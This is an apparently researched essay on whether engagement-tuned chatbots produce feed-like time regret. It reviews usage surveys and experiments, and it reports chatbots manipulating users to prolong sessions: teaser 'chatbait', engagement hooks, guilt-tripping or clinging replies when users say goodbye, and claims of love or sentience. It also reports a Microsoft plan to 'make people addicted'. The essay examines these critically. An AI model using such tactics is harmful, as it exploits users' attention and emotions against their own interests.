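A chatbot company that can prolong conversations may not want to, because it has to pay to compute every reply. A feed company spends very little to show one more existing post, and the extra view may let it sell an advertisement. At Chai, doubling the number of drafts doubled the computing cost of a conversation. The team stayed with four drafts partly for this reason, even though sixteen would have lengthened conversations by a further 14%.

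Advertising can make longer conversations profitable. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements for people on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month plan. A document that an advertising firm shared with buyers that March listed prices as low as $15 per thousand views, or 1.5 cents a view, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. If, hypothetically, one reply in five carried an advertisement, the average reply would bring in 0.3 cents, and a longer conversation would be profitable only if each reply cost less than that. At the launch price, which was four times as high, the limit would be 1.2 cents.

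People on ChatGPT's free tier can give up some of their daily free messages to turn off ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can also pay by the click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. This makes conversation length less important, because someone who clicks on a hotel ad after two minutes is worth more to OpenAI than someone who chats about philosophy all night without clicking on anything.

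In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced the advertisements and promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also said that advertising would not influence the answers. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called the promise about time the hardest of OpenAI's pledges to keep, and noted that Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising. That is a reason to doubt the promise, but not evidence that OpenAI has broken it. The promise also covers only time spent, so OpenAI could keep it while still tuning ChatGPT to bring people back more often.

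Subscriptions create a different incentive. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee and sends twice as many messages costs the company more but pays nothing extra. The most profitable subscriber sends few messages and never cancels, so the company has good reason to want people to come back but little reason to prolong each conversation. The same is true when an employer pays a fixed price per worker and wants the work done quickly. When customers pay for usage, however, longer conversations bring in more money even without advertisements.

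Companies also compete for users before they know how to make money from them. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and told staff that the company would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve the product (Fortune, 2025). This pressure could lead to a better assistant, or to one that, like the April update, merely does well in A/B tests.

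Microsoft's Scout shows that advertising isn't the only reason for a company to want people hooked. Scout is an assistant that acts on a person's behalf, for example by sending emails and editing calendars. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal planning document that listed "make people addicted" as the first of three phases. The passage also describes building tools that would make people depend on the assistant daily. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026), by the technology writer John Battelle, notes that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies.

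Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff that this was "absolutely a non goal" and that he didn't know who had written it. But 404 Media reported in *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* that the document listed its authors, including Omar Shahine, the executive in charge of Scout. A Microsoft spokesperson said the goal was "more time back" for users, not more screen time.

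The document is evidence of what some of Scout's leaders wanted in the spring of 2026, though "addicted" may have been office slang for "keen". It doesn't describe any training on engagement signals or any test used to choose between versions. People could also depend on Scout without spending much time on it. An assistant that clears someone's inbox while she sleeps could become indispensable to her. If she came to regret using it, the reason might be that she could no longer manage without it.

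The evidence for each company looks like this:

| Company and product | Training | Selecting versions | Designing the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's characters, 2023 | A reward model predicted whether users would continue, and chose among drafts | A/B tests of conversation length and return visits | Not documented |
| Meta's characters, 2024–25 | Mainly annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were; predictions of users' next message and thumbs-up helped choose examples | A/B tests of breadth and depth | Unprompted images, which Meta credits with raising breadth |
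| OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Thumbs-up ratings and choices between two replies | A/B tests that included usage; return visits, according to press reports | OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent, and it added break reminders |
| Microsoft's Scout, 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | A plan to "make people addicted", which the chief executive rejected |

### Training on longer-term wellbeing

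Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider of a language model should offer at least one mode optimised for people's long-term wellbeing rather than approval or use. Users would choose whether to switch it on and which role the chatbot takes, such as a "concierge" that does as it is told or a "coach" that challenges them, and they could always overrule it. The paper suggests reduced regret as one of the signals for training such a mode.

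The paper bases its case on when users give feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to send an angry message to his brother may like a reply that says yes and give it a thumbs-up. He will know only days later whether the advice was good, and by then nobody asks him. Chatbots are therefore trained on the thumbs-up, which is immediate and plentiful.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to train on. If a woman says after a month that she regrets how much she relied on a chatbot, developers can't easily tell which of its 600 replies training should discourage. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. It gets worse as the delay grows, because more of what happens to her has nothing to do with the chatbot.

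The problem is easier to manage within a single conversation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, trained chatbots on how conversations ended. At each turn, the chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the software continued the conversation from each one with a simulated user. Replies that more often led to a good ending counted as better, even if the user's next message was no warmer.

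Wang and colleagues defined "engagement" by how a conversation ended, not how long it lasted. A conversation about emotional support ended well if the simulated user had no negative feelings left to express. For conversations about charity, a larger donation was a better ending, up to two dollars. Choosing an ending to aim for carries a risk, since people can regret a donation that someone talked them into.

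A reward based on regret would have a similar weakness. If Williams and colleagues are right that training finds any route to a higher score, a chatbot could lower reported regret by persuading people that their time had been well spent. The reward would also require answers from a great many users, or good predictions of those answers, which feed companies have struggled to make.

A company could start smaller by leaving its training unchanged and adding a question about regret to its A/B tests. Meta, for example, would only have to ask some people in each group whether they would rather have spent the time on something else. If a version raised engagement depth by 19%, the answers would help show whether people were glad they had talked longer.

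## How a chatbot can prolong a conversation

The second condition for feed-like regret is that the chatbot can prolong a session regardless of why the user opened it. Feeds do this with recommended content. For example, someone might open Instagram to answer a cousin, then stay to watch a stranger's video. A chatbot has no posts from other people to show her, so it would have to prolong the session with what it writes or with features that the company builds around the conversation.

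### Closing questions and teasers

Many chatbot replies end with a question or an offer. For example, a chatbot might tell a man how long to roast a chicken, then offer to suggest a gravy. He can continue the conversation by saying "yes" instead of thinking of another topic. The offer may be useful, and some questions are necessary, since the roasting time depends on the chicken's weight. Teasers are harder to defend, because the chatbot hints at something worth knowing but withholds it, so the user has to send another message to find out.

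In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit shared examples of such teasers. One answer about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake stylists make", according to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. Nine days after the discussion, OpenAI announced an update with less "teaser-style phrasing" in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), and in May it introduced a default model that it said asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI would have had little reason to make either change if it only wanted more messages. But it didn't publish how common the teasers had been, or whether conversations became shorter without them.

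*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general models for "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Each model replied to opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies. The best and worst models differed by more than 50 percentage points in how often they used hooks. Grok-4.7 used them least, while Claude Opus 4.6 itself used one in about 36% of its replies checked.

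The researchers chose messages that had already drawn a hook from an older model, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Slightly rewording the user's message reversed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, the highest rate for any behaviour they tested. The benchmark measures only what models write, so it can't show whether hooks made anyone stay longer.

One experiment suggests that chatbots may keep people talking by asking questions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compared two versions of a persuasive chatbot, one of which adapted to people's bodily signals. On average, 68% of the adaptive version's replies contained a question mark, against 92% for the other version, and its conversations were 0.77 turns shorter. But the versions differed in other ways too, and more direct replies might have settled the argument sooner.

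### Replies the user can tap

Some software also suggests replies for the user to send. Using one is the closest thing in a chat to scrolling a feed, because the user doesn't have to think of something to say or type it.

In October 2026, OpenAI began testing suggested messages in Codex, its coding tool, with some Pro subscribers. After Codex responds, a possible next message may appear in the message box. The user can accept it with Tab and edit it, but still has to send it. The feature is on by default. The announcement includes no figures on whether people send more messages with it.

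When a coding tool correctly guesses the user's next message and suggests "now run the tests", it probably helps the user finish sooner. In a companion app, a suggestion such as "tell me more about your childhood" could prolong the conversation instead, because there is no task to finish.

### When the user says goodbye

The best evidence that a chatbot can keep people talking comes from companion apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Unlike feed users, some chatbot users say goodbye, which gives the software a clear sign that they are about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some groups of the longest conversations, more than half included one.

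The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a character and say goodbye, 200 times per app. In PolyBuzz and Talkie, well over half of the replies tried to keep the user there, for example by guilt-tripping them or promising something more. The share was 31% in Replika, 26.5% in Character.ai and 13.5% in Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did this. Among the five apps that did, Chai had the lowest share even though it had built a reward model to predict the user's next message, so engagement tuning doesn't automatically produce such appeals.

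The paper's headline figure, that apps tried to stop the user leaving after 37% of farewells, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. No real user was leaving in these tests, although the abstract calls the farewells real. If the same rate applied to conversations with real users, between 4% and 9% of them would contain both a farewell and an attempt to stop the user leaving. Those would tend to be the longer conversations, so the attempts would mostly reach people who had already talked a good deal.

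To find out whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. The software then told each person to send a farewell, and answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five appeals, chosen at random. After that, people could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app. (Its plain goodbye was slightly cooler in tone.)

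| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
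| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every appeal kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The hint of one more thing to say had by far the largest effect on the number of messages, at 1.31 standard deviations, and the claim to exist solely for the user had the smallest, at 0.43. The abstract's figure of an increase of up to 14 times sounds large mainly because hardly anyone stayed after a plain goodbye. The hint added about 80 seconds and a little over three messages.

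Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five appeals. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone wrote again after an appeal. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, like the participant who told the character that had grabbed them to try again after eight that evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on much of a relationship.

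People's ratings of how much they wanted to quit the app suggest which appeals a company would keep after A/B testing. Grabbing the user or claiming to exist only for them made people want to leave, so a company that tracked return visits might drop both. The hint didn't make people want to leave, although they found it more manipulative than the plain goodbye. A company could therefore see longer sessions with no loss of users, and keep the hint.

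An important weakness of the experiment is that people said goodbye because the software told them to, during a session the researchers were paying them for. Someone who actually wants to go to bed may be harder to keep in the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues also didn't ask about regret, and few people would regret losing 80 seconds.

### Messages the chatbot sends first

A chatbot can also start a conversation, which creates a visit instead of lengthening one, much as a phone notification does. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that carry out tasks with little supervision and keep working between conversations. Since late October, a dot has been able to text some American subscribers unprompted with updates that may be relevant to them. According to Fortune, OpenAI has since opened dots to people who pay $20 a month.

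A text saying that a flight is late could save a woman from checking five times, while a text asking how her interview went might start an hour's conversation that she hadn't planned. OpenAI's announcement describes messages more like the flight alert, but it includes no data on what people do after a dot texts them. The nearest measurement comes from Meta, which attributed a small rise in use to pictures that its characters sent unasked during conversations.

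### Affection and claims of sentience

A chatbot that declares its love, or claims to have feelings, might prolong conversations by giving the user a relationship to keep up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 4,761 conversations, containing 391,562 messages, from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, so the evidence is largely about a general assistant that some people came to treat as a companion.

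The researchers had a language model label each message for features such as romantic interest. It judged that the chatbot had claimed or implied sentience in 21% of its messages. Then, for each feature, they estimated how much of the conversation was still to come:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the feature, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation already over)

After a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, the conversation went on more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position (e to the power of b was above two). After a claim of sentience, the remaining conversation seems to have been more than 50% longer, although the paper's wording is unclear.

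This doesn't show that the declarations made the conversations longer. Suppose one user carries on a romance with a chatbot over 200 messages, while another asks about physics for 20. Halfway through, the first has 100 messages left and the second has 10. The formula would give a tenfold difference even if nothing the chatbot wrote had affected how long either user stayed. Because it measures position as a fraction of the whole conversation, it mostly compares long conversations with short ones.

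The estimates also compare different people, so loneliness could explain why someone both talks about love and talks for hours. Affection may also grow out of long conversations. The chatbot often seems to have followed the user's lead, since it was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, but they also conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is a causal claim.

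In the randomised farewell experiment, a character's claim to exist solely for the user kept people talking for an extra 26 seconds, less than any other appeal did. But they had known the character for only 15 minutes, and the same words might have much more effect on someone who had talked to it every night for a year.

### The effort of replying

All of these techniques have to overcome the effort of continuing a conversation, which is greater than the effort of continuing to scroll. A feed supplies the next item automatically or after a flick of the thumb, while a chatbot usually waits for the user to think of something to say and write it. The chatbot's reply also follows the user's subject. Someone who asks about a boiler will read about boilers, whereas a feed can switch from boilers to a celebrity divorce in a second.

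In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user who goes on automatically with probability p sees an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Writing a message is rarely automatic, so p should be lower in a chat than in a feed, and this makes a large difference:

| p | Unwanted exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 |

At 0.2, the user would have one unwanted exchange in every four conversations, on average. At 0.5, she would have one in each. (An exchange can take longer than a short video, particularly if the chatbot writes a long reply, so the numbers don't translate directly into minutes.)

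The rate at which people continue a conversation gives a rough upper limit on p, because in the model they also continue when they want more. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and found that visitors continued about 51% of the time after each of the second to sixth turns. For a typical visitor, p could then be at most about 0.51, or about one unwanted exchange. But these visitors were testing chatbots rather than confiding in one, and the average could include a few people with a p of 0.9, who would each have nine unwanted exchanges.

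The same study suggests that small delays can shorten a chat. Slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. On later turns, when the wait was twice as long as usual, the share of visitors who continued was about 2.6 percentage points lower, though a stricter estimate was smaller and compatible with no effect.

The farewell experiment shows how easily a chatbot can keep people talking even though they have to write each reply. If we treat every message after the goodbye as unwanted, p is about 0.19 after a plain goodbye (0.23 messages) and about 0.78 after the hint (3.60 messages). Having to write didn't protect people much because they needed to write so little, with messages after the hint averaging about five words.

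Newer features reduce the effort further. A suggested reply takes a keystroke or two, and in a spoken conversation "go on" is enough. Since April 2026, according to OpenAI, people have been able to talk to ChatGPT hands-free in cars that support Apple's CarPlay. In October the company introduced a model that can start answering and then add more findings without another prompt, which makes it slightly more like a feed.

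Agents such as dots and Muse can go further still, because they act without waiting for a message. But their background work takes none of the user's time unless she stops to look at it. An agent that sends one summary each evening could take less of her time than a chatbot she has to ask twenty questions. It would resemble a feed only if its updates kept drawing her back.

The second condition is therefore better supported for some companion apps than for general assistants. These apps respond to a goodbye with appeals that can keep people in the conversation for another minute or two. Assistants do produce hooks, but there is still little evidence that these lengthen sessions.

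### People who notice

Some users recognise these techniques and resent them. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One said that every chat ended with a series of questions, and thought the companies had borrowed the idea from social media. Another had told the chatbot to shut up. A third told it to stop asking questions, and it replied that it wouldn't bother them.

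The researchers see this as a way to retain users. It may also happen simply because the software answers every message, including a request to stop. People can always close the app without writing anything, and most seem to have done so in the conversations De Freitas and colleagues examined.

Noticing manipulation can also drive people away. One of the 18 said that learning about manipulative goodbyes in character chatbots had "started to push me away from those platforms". After the farewell experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the character had been "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend. This is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts when a company raises p too high, although a few remarks can't show how many people leave for this reason.

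Other people stop using companion chatbots without apparent difficulty. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games each day. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of the word-game group. People who seek out a companion may well be more attached to it than people who get one from a researcher.

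## What people open a chatbot to do, and whether they drift

The third condition for feed-like regret is that people open a chatbot without a clear aim, or drift from the one they had. In the session studies of feeds, people regretted aimless visits most and visits to get something done least. If chatbots follow the same pattern, people would regret opening one to fill an empty evening more than opening one to fix a spreadsheet.

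### What people use assistants for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by topic. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as a workout plan or tutoring, 24% were requests for information, and 24% involved writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 48 million messages about relationships and personal reflection, and 10 million for games and role-play.

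More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, but these can still have a practical purpose, like planning a week of dinners or making sense of a blood test.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also labels what users seemed to want back, with 49% for "asking", 40% for "doing" (getting ChatGPT to produce something) and 11% for "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action, so it is the closest of the three to aimless use.

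Expressing may have become more common. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites a global OpenAI figure of 18.1%, although OpenAI may have labelled messages differently each time. The main uses have changed less. Guidance, writing and information were still the most common in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

People who tell a chatbot something personal often want help with a task too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2025 study, analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, expressive conversations grew to a fifth or more of use, but they combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request. For example, a woman might write that her father has died and ask for help with the eulogy.

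Surveys count people instead of messages. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, reports that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 25% for fun or entertainment. Those are shares of all adults, including the 51% who don't use chatbots. Among users, the shares are about twice as high.

| Ever uses a chatbot | All US adults | Chatbot users |
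|---|---|---|
| To search for information | 42% | 86% |
| For tasks at work (employed people only) | 38% | 63% |
| For fun or entertainment | 25% | 51% |
| To create or edit images or videos | 24% | 48% |
| For medical advice | 20% | 42% |
| For emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% |
| For companionship | 4% | 8% |

Half of users have turned to a chatbot for fun at least once. Someone who once requested a limerick counts the same as someone who plays a text adventure every night, so the survey doesn't show how many visits were for fun, or whether people use chatbots much as they use feeds.

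Teenagers also mention practical uses most. According to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, a post from a school boards' association, a February 2026 Pew report found that 57% had used chatbots to find information and 54% for help with schoolwork. The schoolwork figure is a share of all teenagers, since another 45% said they hadn't used chatbots for schoolwork.

What people use a chatbot for also depends on the product. *ShareChat* (2025) examined publicly shared conversations and found that users were looking for information in 63% of messages to Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, compared with 34% of messages to ChatGPT. Figures for ChatGPT are therefore a poor guide to how people use apps that offer fictional romantic partners.

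### What people want from companion apps

Few American adults use such apps. In the Pew survey, 3% said they used Character.ai. Much of the evidence about what users want from these apps comes from people who think they use them too much.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. It classified 125 as escapist role-play, in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds, 86 as companionship, and 13 as "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people are drawn by knowledge rather than company. The rest had no clear type.

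These numbers come from people who feel they have lost control of their chatbot use, so they don't show what most companion users want. They do suggest that this loss of control more often involves fiction and company than curiosity. Some of the role-players said they were escaping from stress or disappointment, much as people in the feed studies scrolled to avoid a task.

### What the feed findings predict

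By analogy with feeds, people should regret little of the time they spend with a chatbot when they open it for a task and leave once they have what they need. For example, someone might ask how to descale a kettle, read the answer and go and do it. People should have more regrets when they open a chatbot out of habit or boredom, or to avoid something else.

It is harder to predict whether people who open a companion app out of loneliness will regret it. People seldom regretted opening social media to communicate, and lonely people open companion apps for the same reason. They may have nothing to regret if talking to a character satisfies them as much as messaging a friend would. But if they are just as lonely when they stop, the time may seem more like time spent scrolling.

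One entry in Shen and colleagues' collection illustrates the second possibility. In the researchers' paraphrase, the writer remembered crying about having spent so much time on something imaginary. The writer had kept going because it felt good, but eventually was just lonely again.

Other accounts suggest that people use chatbots when they have nothing better to do. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found 18 posts, or 5.7%, in which teenagers said they used chatbots less once they had more of a social life or other priorities. Someone with no friends to see gives up less by talking to a character and may therefore regret it less, though that could change if they later make friends and look back.

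### Opening a chatbot out of habit

About half of chatbot users in the Pew survey used one at least once a day, and 8% said they used one almost constantly. Frequent use can become a habit, but it may be quite different from the habit of checking a feed.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults described what it means to depend on AI. They mentioned habitual use and turning to a chatbot whether or not it suited the occasion. Some noticed that dependent users "always have ChatGPT open". Participants also talked about saving time, and one had stopped doing their own research because a chatbot was quicker.

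A woman who opens ChatGPT whenever she has an email to write has a habit of handing over that task. She opens it automatically, but with an aim each time. She might come to regret that she can no longer write a decent email herself, which is different from regretting a wasted evening. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* offers little evidence that people open assistants for no reason, as they sometimes do with feeds.

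Some users of companion chatbots describe something closer to compulsive checking. A Character.AI user quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) spent breaks, lunch and all free time at home on the app, and added, "I even used to skip classes to use it." A teenager in the study of Reddit narratives wanted to study more but couldn't break the habit of talking to bots. Individual accounts like these can't show how common the behavior is.

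### Whether the purpose holds

Even people who start with an aim can lose it. (Technical papers use "intent drift" for something else. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, it means that a model keeps acting on a request the user has since changed.)

A study in a programming course came close to measuring how much users themselves drift from what they opened a chatbot to do. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development*, Wittig, Mailach and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students a chatbot to use during a four-month web project. Before each conversation, students had to choose an intention, such as generating code or debugging, from a list or write their own. Two of the researchers later read 135 conversations and judged what each message was for.

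In 52 conversations, every message matched the stated intention. In 35, the first message already didn't match, which suggests that the student had picked the wrong item from the list or wasn't sure what they wanted. In the other 48 (36%), the student began as stated and then moved to something else, often soon after the first answer.

That is a lot of drift, but much of it was from one part of the job to another. Students who had asked for code often went on to ask about the programming language, perhaps because they needed to understand the code. By contrast, people in Guo and colleagues' study who opened social media to send a message and then drifted often ended up looking at recommended posts. The programming study also probably included little idle use, because the researchers analysed only conversations that students had marked as being for the project.

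One group of students had a version of the chatbot that suggested follow-up questions and gave advice on writing better prompts. These suggestions did not appear to make students drift. In this group, 47% of conversations matched the stated intention throughout, compared with 38% for the plain chatbot, though the difference could be due to chance. The group's conversations also did not contain reliably more messages. But the researchers designed these suggestions to help students with their project, and a company that tuned its suggestions on engagement might get a different result.

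Conversation length gives another hint about whether people drift. Ma and colleagues studied 37,845 Australian conversations from a service that offered free access to chatbots in return for permission to record the chats. Conversations about tutoring or health averaged 3.13 turns, and those about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96. Greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05, so at most one such conversation in twenty went past the first exchange. Chitchat would probably last longer if people with nothing particular to say tended to get drawn in. But many of these users may have typed "hello" just to test the service, and people who want a long chat may prefer a companion app.

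For companion apps, the evidence that people stay longer than they intend is again mostly anecdotal. Several Character.AI users posted screenshots showing more than 19 hours on the app in a day, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. A teenager in the Reddit narratives reported 89 hours in a week, nearly 13 hours a day, and asked, "how did that even happen?" Someone with a large intention gap might ask that. But people alarmed by their screen time are much more likely to post about it than people who stopped when they planned to.

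For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI rather than relying on people who seek help online. Users who felt more engaged with their companion also scored higher on dependence, which included an urge to use it "more and more". The researchers measured both at the same time, so it isn't clear which came first. An urge to return is also different from staying too long, since someone can look forward to a companion all day and still stop when they meant to.

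### Why logs can't measure the intention gap

Chatterji and colleagues used software to infer people's purposes from the text of their messages. They didn't ask users what they had intended to do, so the data can't show how far their use departed from those intentions.

Having to type also makes idle use look purposeful. If someone is bored and asks ChatGPT which dinosaur was the fastest, the software will probably classify the message as information-seeking. Still, idle curiosity is unlikely to explain most requests for writing and practical guidance, so most use of general assistants probably begins with an aim.

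It is harder to tell whether people keep to that aim. In an invented example, Nadia has an essay due at noon tomorrow. At 10:40 p.m. she opens ChatGPT to find out how to cite a court case, expecting it to take five minutes, and she closes it at 11:35.

| Time | What she asks for | Likely label in the log | How she sees it the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | How to cite a court case | Information | What she came for |
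| 10:45 | A revision timetable for the term | Practical guidance | Useful, but it could have waited |
| 11:00 | A comparison of five note-taking apps | Information | Putting off the essay |
| 11:15 | A plan for learning Italian by summer | Practical guidance | Putting off the essay |

The student planned to spend five minutes and stayed for 55. She went to bed with the essay unwritten and wishes she had spent the time on it. The log records how long she stayed but not how long she had planned to, so anyone reading it would see four sensible requests and a productive student. She may even have given the timetable a thumbs-up.

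Two students could leave identical chat logs and only one of them regret the time, because the other had finished his essay and set the evening aside to get organised. Researchers could tell them apart only by asking about their plans at the start. The students in Wittig and colleagues' study already had to say what they wanted before every conversation, so asking how many minutes they planned to spend would have added only one question.

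## What studies of chatbot users have measured

The fourth condition for feed-like regret is that chatbot use displaces something the user values more, and the fifth is that the user later recognises the loss. No published study appears to have asked chatbot users about regret session by session, as Ahmed and colleagues did with social media users. So nobody yet knows what share of chatbot sessions people regret, or whether that share is higher for companion chatbots than for general assistants. Researchers have instead measured outcomes such as loneliness, attachment and time spent with other people, which can suggest that users lost something but not that they regret it.

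After their week of surveys, Ahmed and colleagues showed 16 participants a summary of their own sessions and ratings, then asked which sessions they regretted most and least, and what had made them stop. This method would be easy to copy in a study of chatbot users. Saved conversations might help people remember even better than a summary does, because they show what each session was about.

### Questions that come close

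Some chatbot studies have measured regret, but not regret over lost time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants reported how much they regretted the information they shared or the decisions they made during the study, which is closer to regret over consequences. Personalisation did not reliably change their answers.

The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues included the statement "I felt remorse, regret about trying to end the conversation". This is nearly the opposite of time regret, because someone who agrees with it feels bad about trying to leave, not about having stayed.

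Individual users do describe something like time regret. A writer for Android Authority recalled that "AI doom-chatting" with a general assistant had taken up more and more of the day, displacing activities the writer missed. The writer cut back, returned to refinishing furniture and doing crafts with a young son, and now sets a timer before going down "an AI rabbit hole". But the writer cut back on online videos at the same time, so the chatbot may account for only part of the lost time.

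### Addiction scales

Researchers have surveyed chatbot users about addiction much more often than about regret. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found 37 studies of "problematic" AI use, 21 of them from 2025. Almost all were surveys, most questioned people only once, and 20 of the 37 used college or university students. Researchers also disagreed about whether "dependence" and "addiction" mean the same thing.

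*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan, 2026) uses a four-part scale that measures how central AI is to a student's day, how much the student relies on it in place of their own effort, whether they use it to manage their mood, and whether it harms the rest of their life. A high score need not mean lost time, since a student who has a chatbot write her essays could score high on reliance and have more free time as a result. Daily users scored higher on all four parts, but the survey can't show whether frequent use caused the problems.

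Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors, counted use as problematic only if people lost control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or carried on despite real harm. They also distinguished fondness from psychological attachment, which would require a person to want to stay close to the chatbot, turn to it in distress, draw confidence from it to explore the world, and feel distress when separated from it.

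The review concluded that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. This doesn't rule out addiction among users, because the review covered only 12 studies and the reviewers don't claim to have found every relevant one. The records of their original search had not survived, so they rechecked each study. They grouped the studies by technology, such as robots, scripted chatbots and language models, not by whether a company had tuned the product on engagement.

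*People are not becoming "AIholic"* is similarly sceptical about ChatGPT addiction. It notes that researchers had already produced at least four scales to measure it, all modelled on the criteria for substance abuse, and warns against treating heavy or habitual use as an illness. The warning seems right, but if chatbots cause time regret, most of it will probably be among people no clinician would call addicted.

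### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* an experience, the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, the urge to seek it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep buying scratch cards long after they have stopped being fun. If the same happened with a chatbot, people would keep opening it while enjoying each visit less, and they might well regret those visits.

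*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to a chatbot in a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

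The researchers wanted to change how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship while leaving its other abilities alone. To do this they used a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a second list that pushes those numbers towards friendlier behaviour. The chatbot then jokes more, talks as if it had feelings and a past, and takes more interest in the user. As it wrote, software made this adjustment:

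steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

When λ is 0, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) behaves as usual. At 1 it seeks a relationship most strongly, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomized whether the person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

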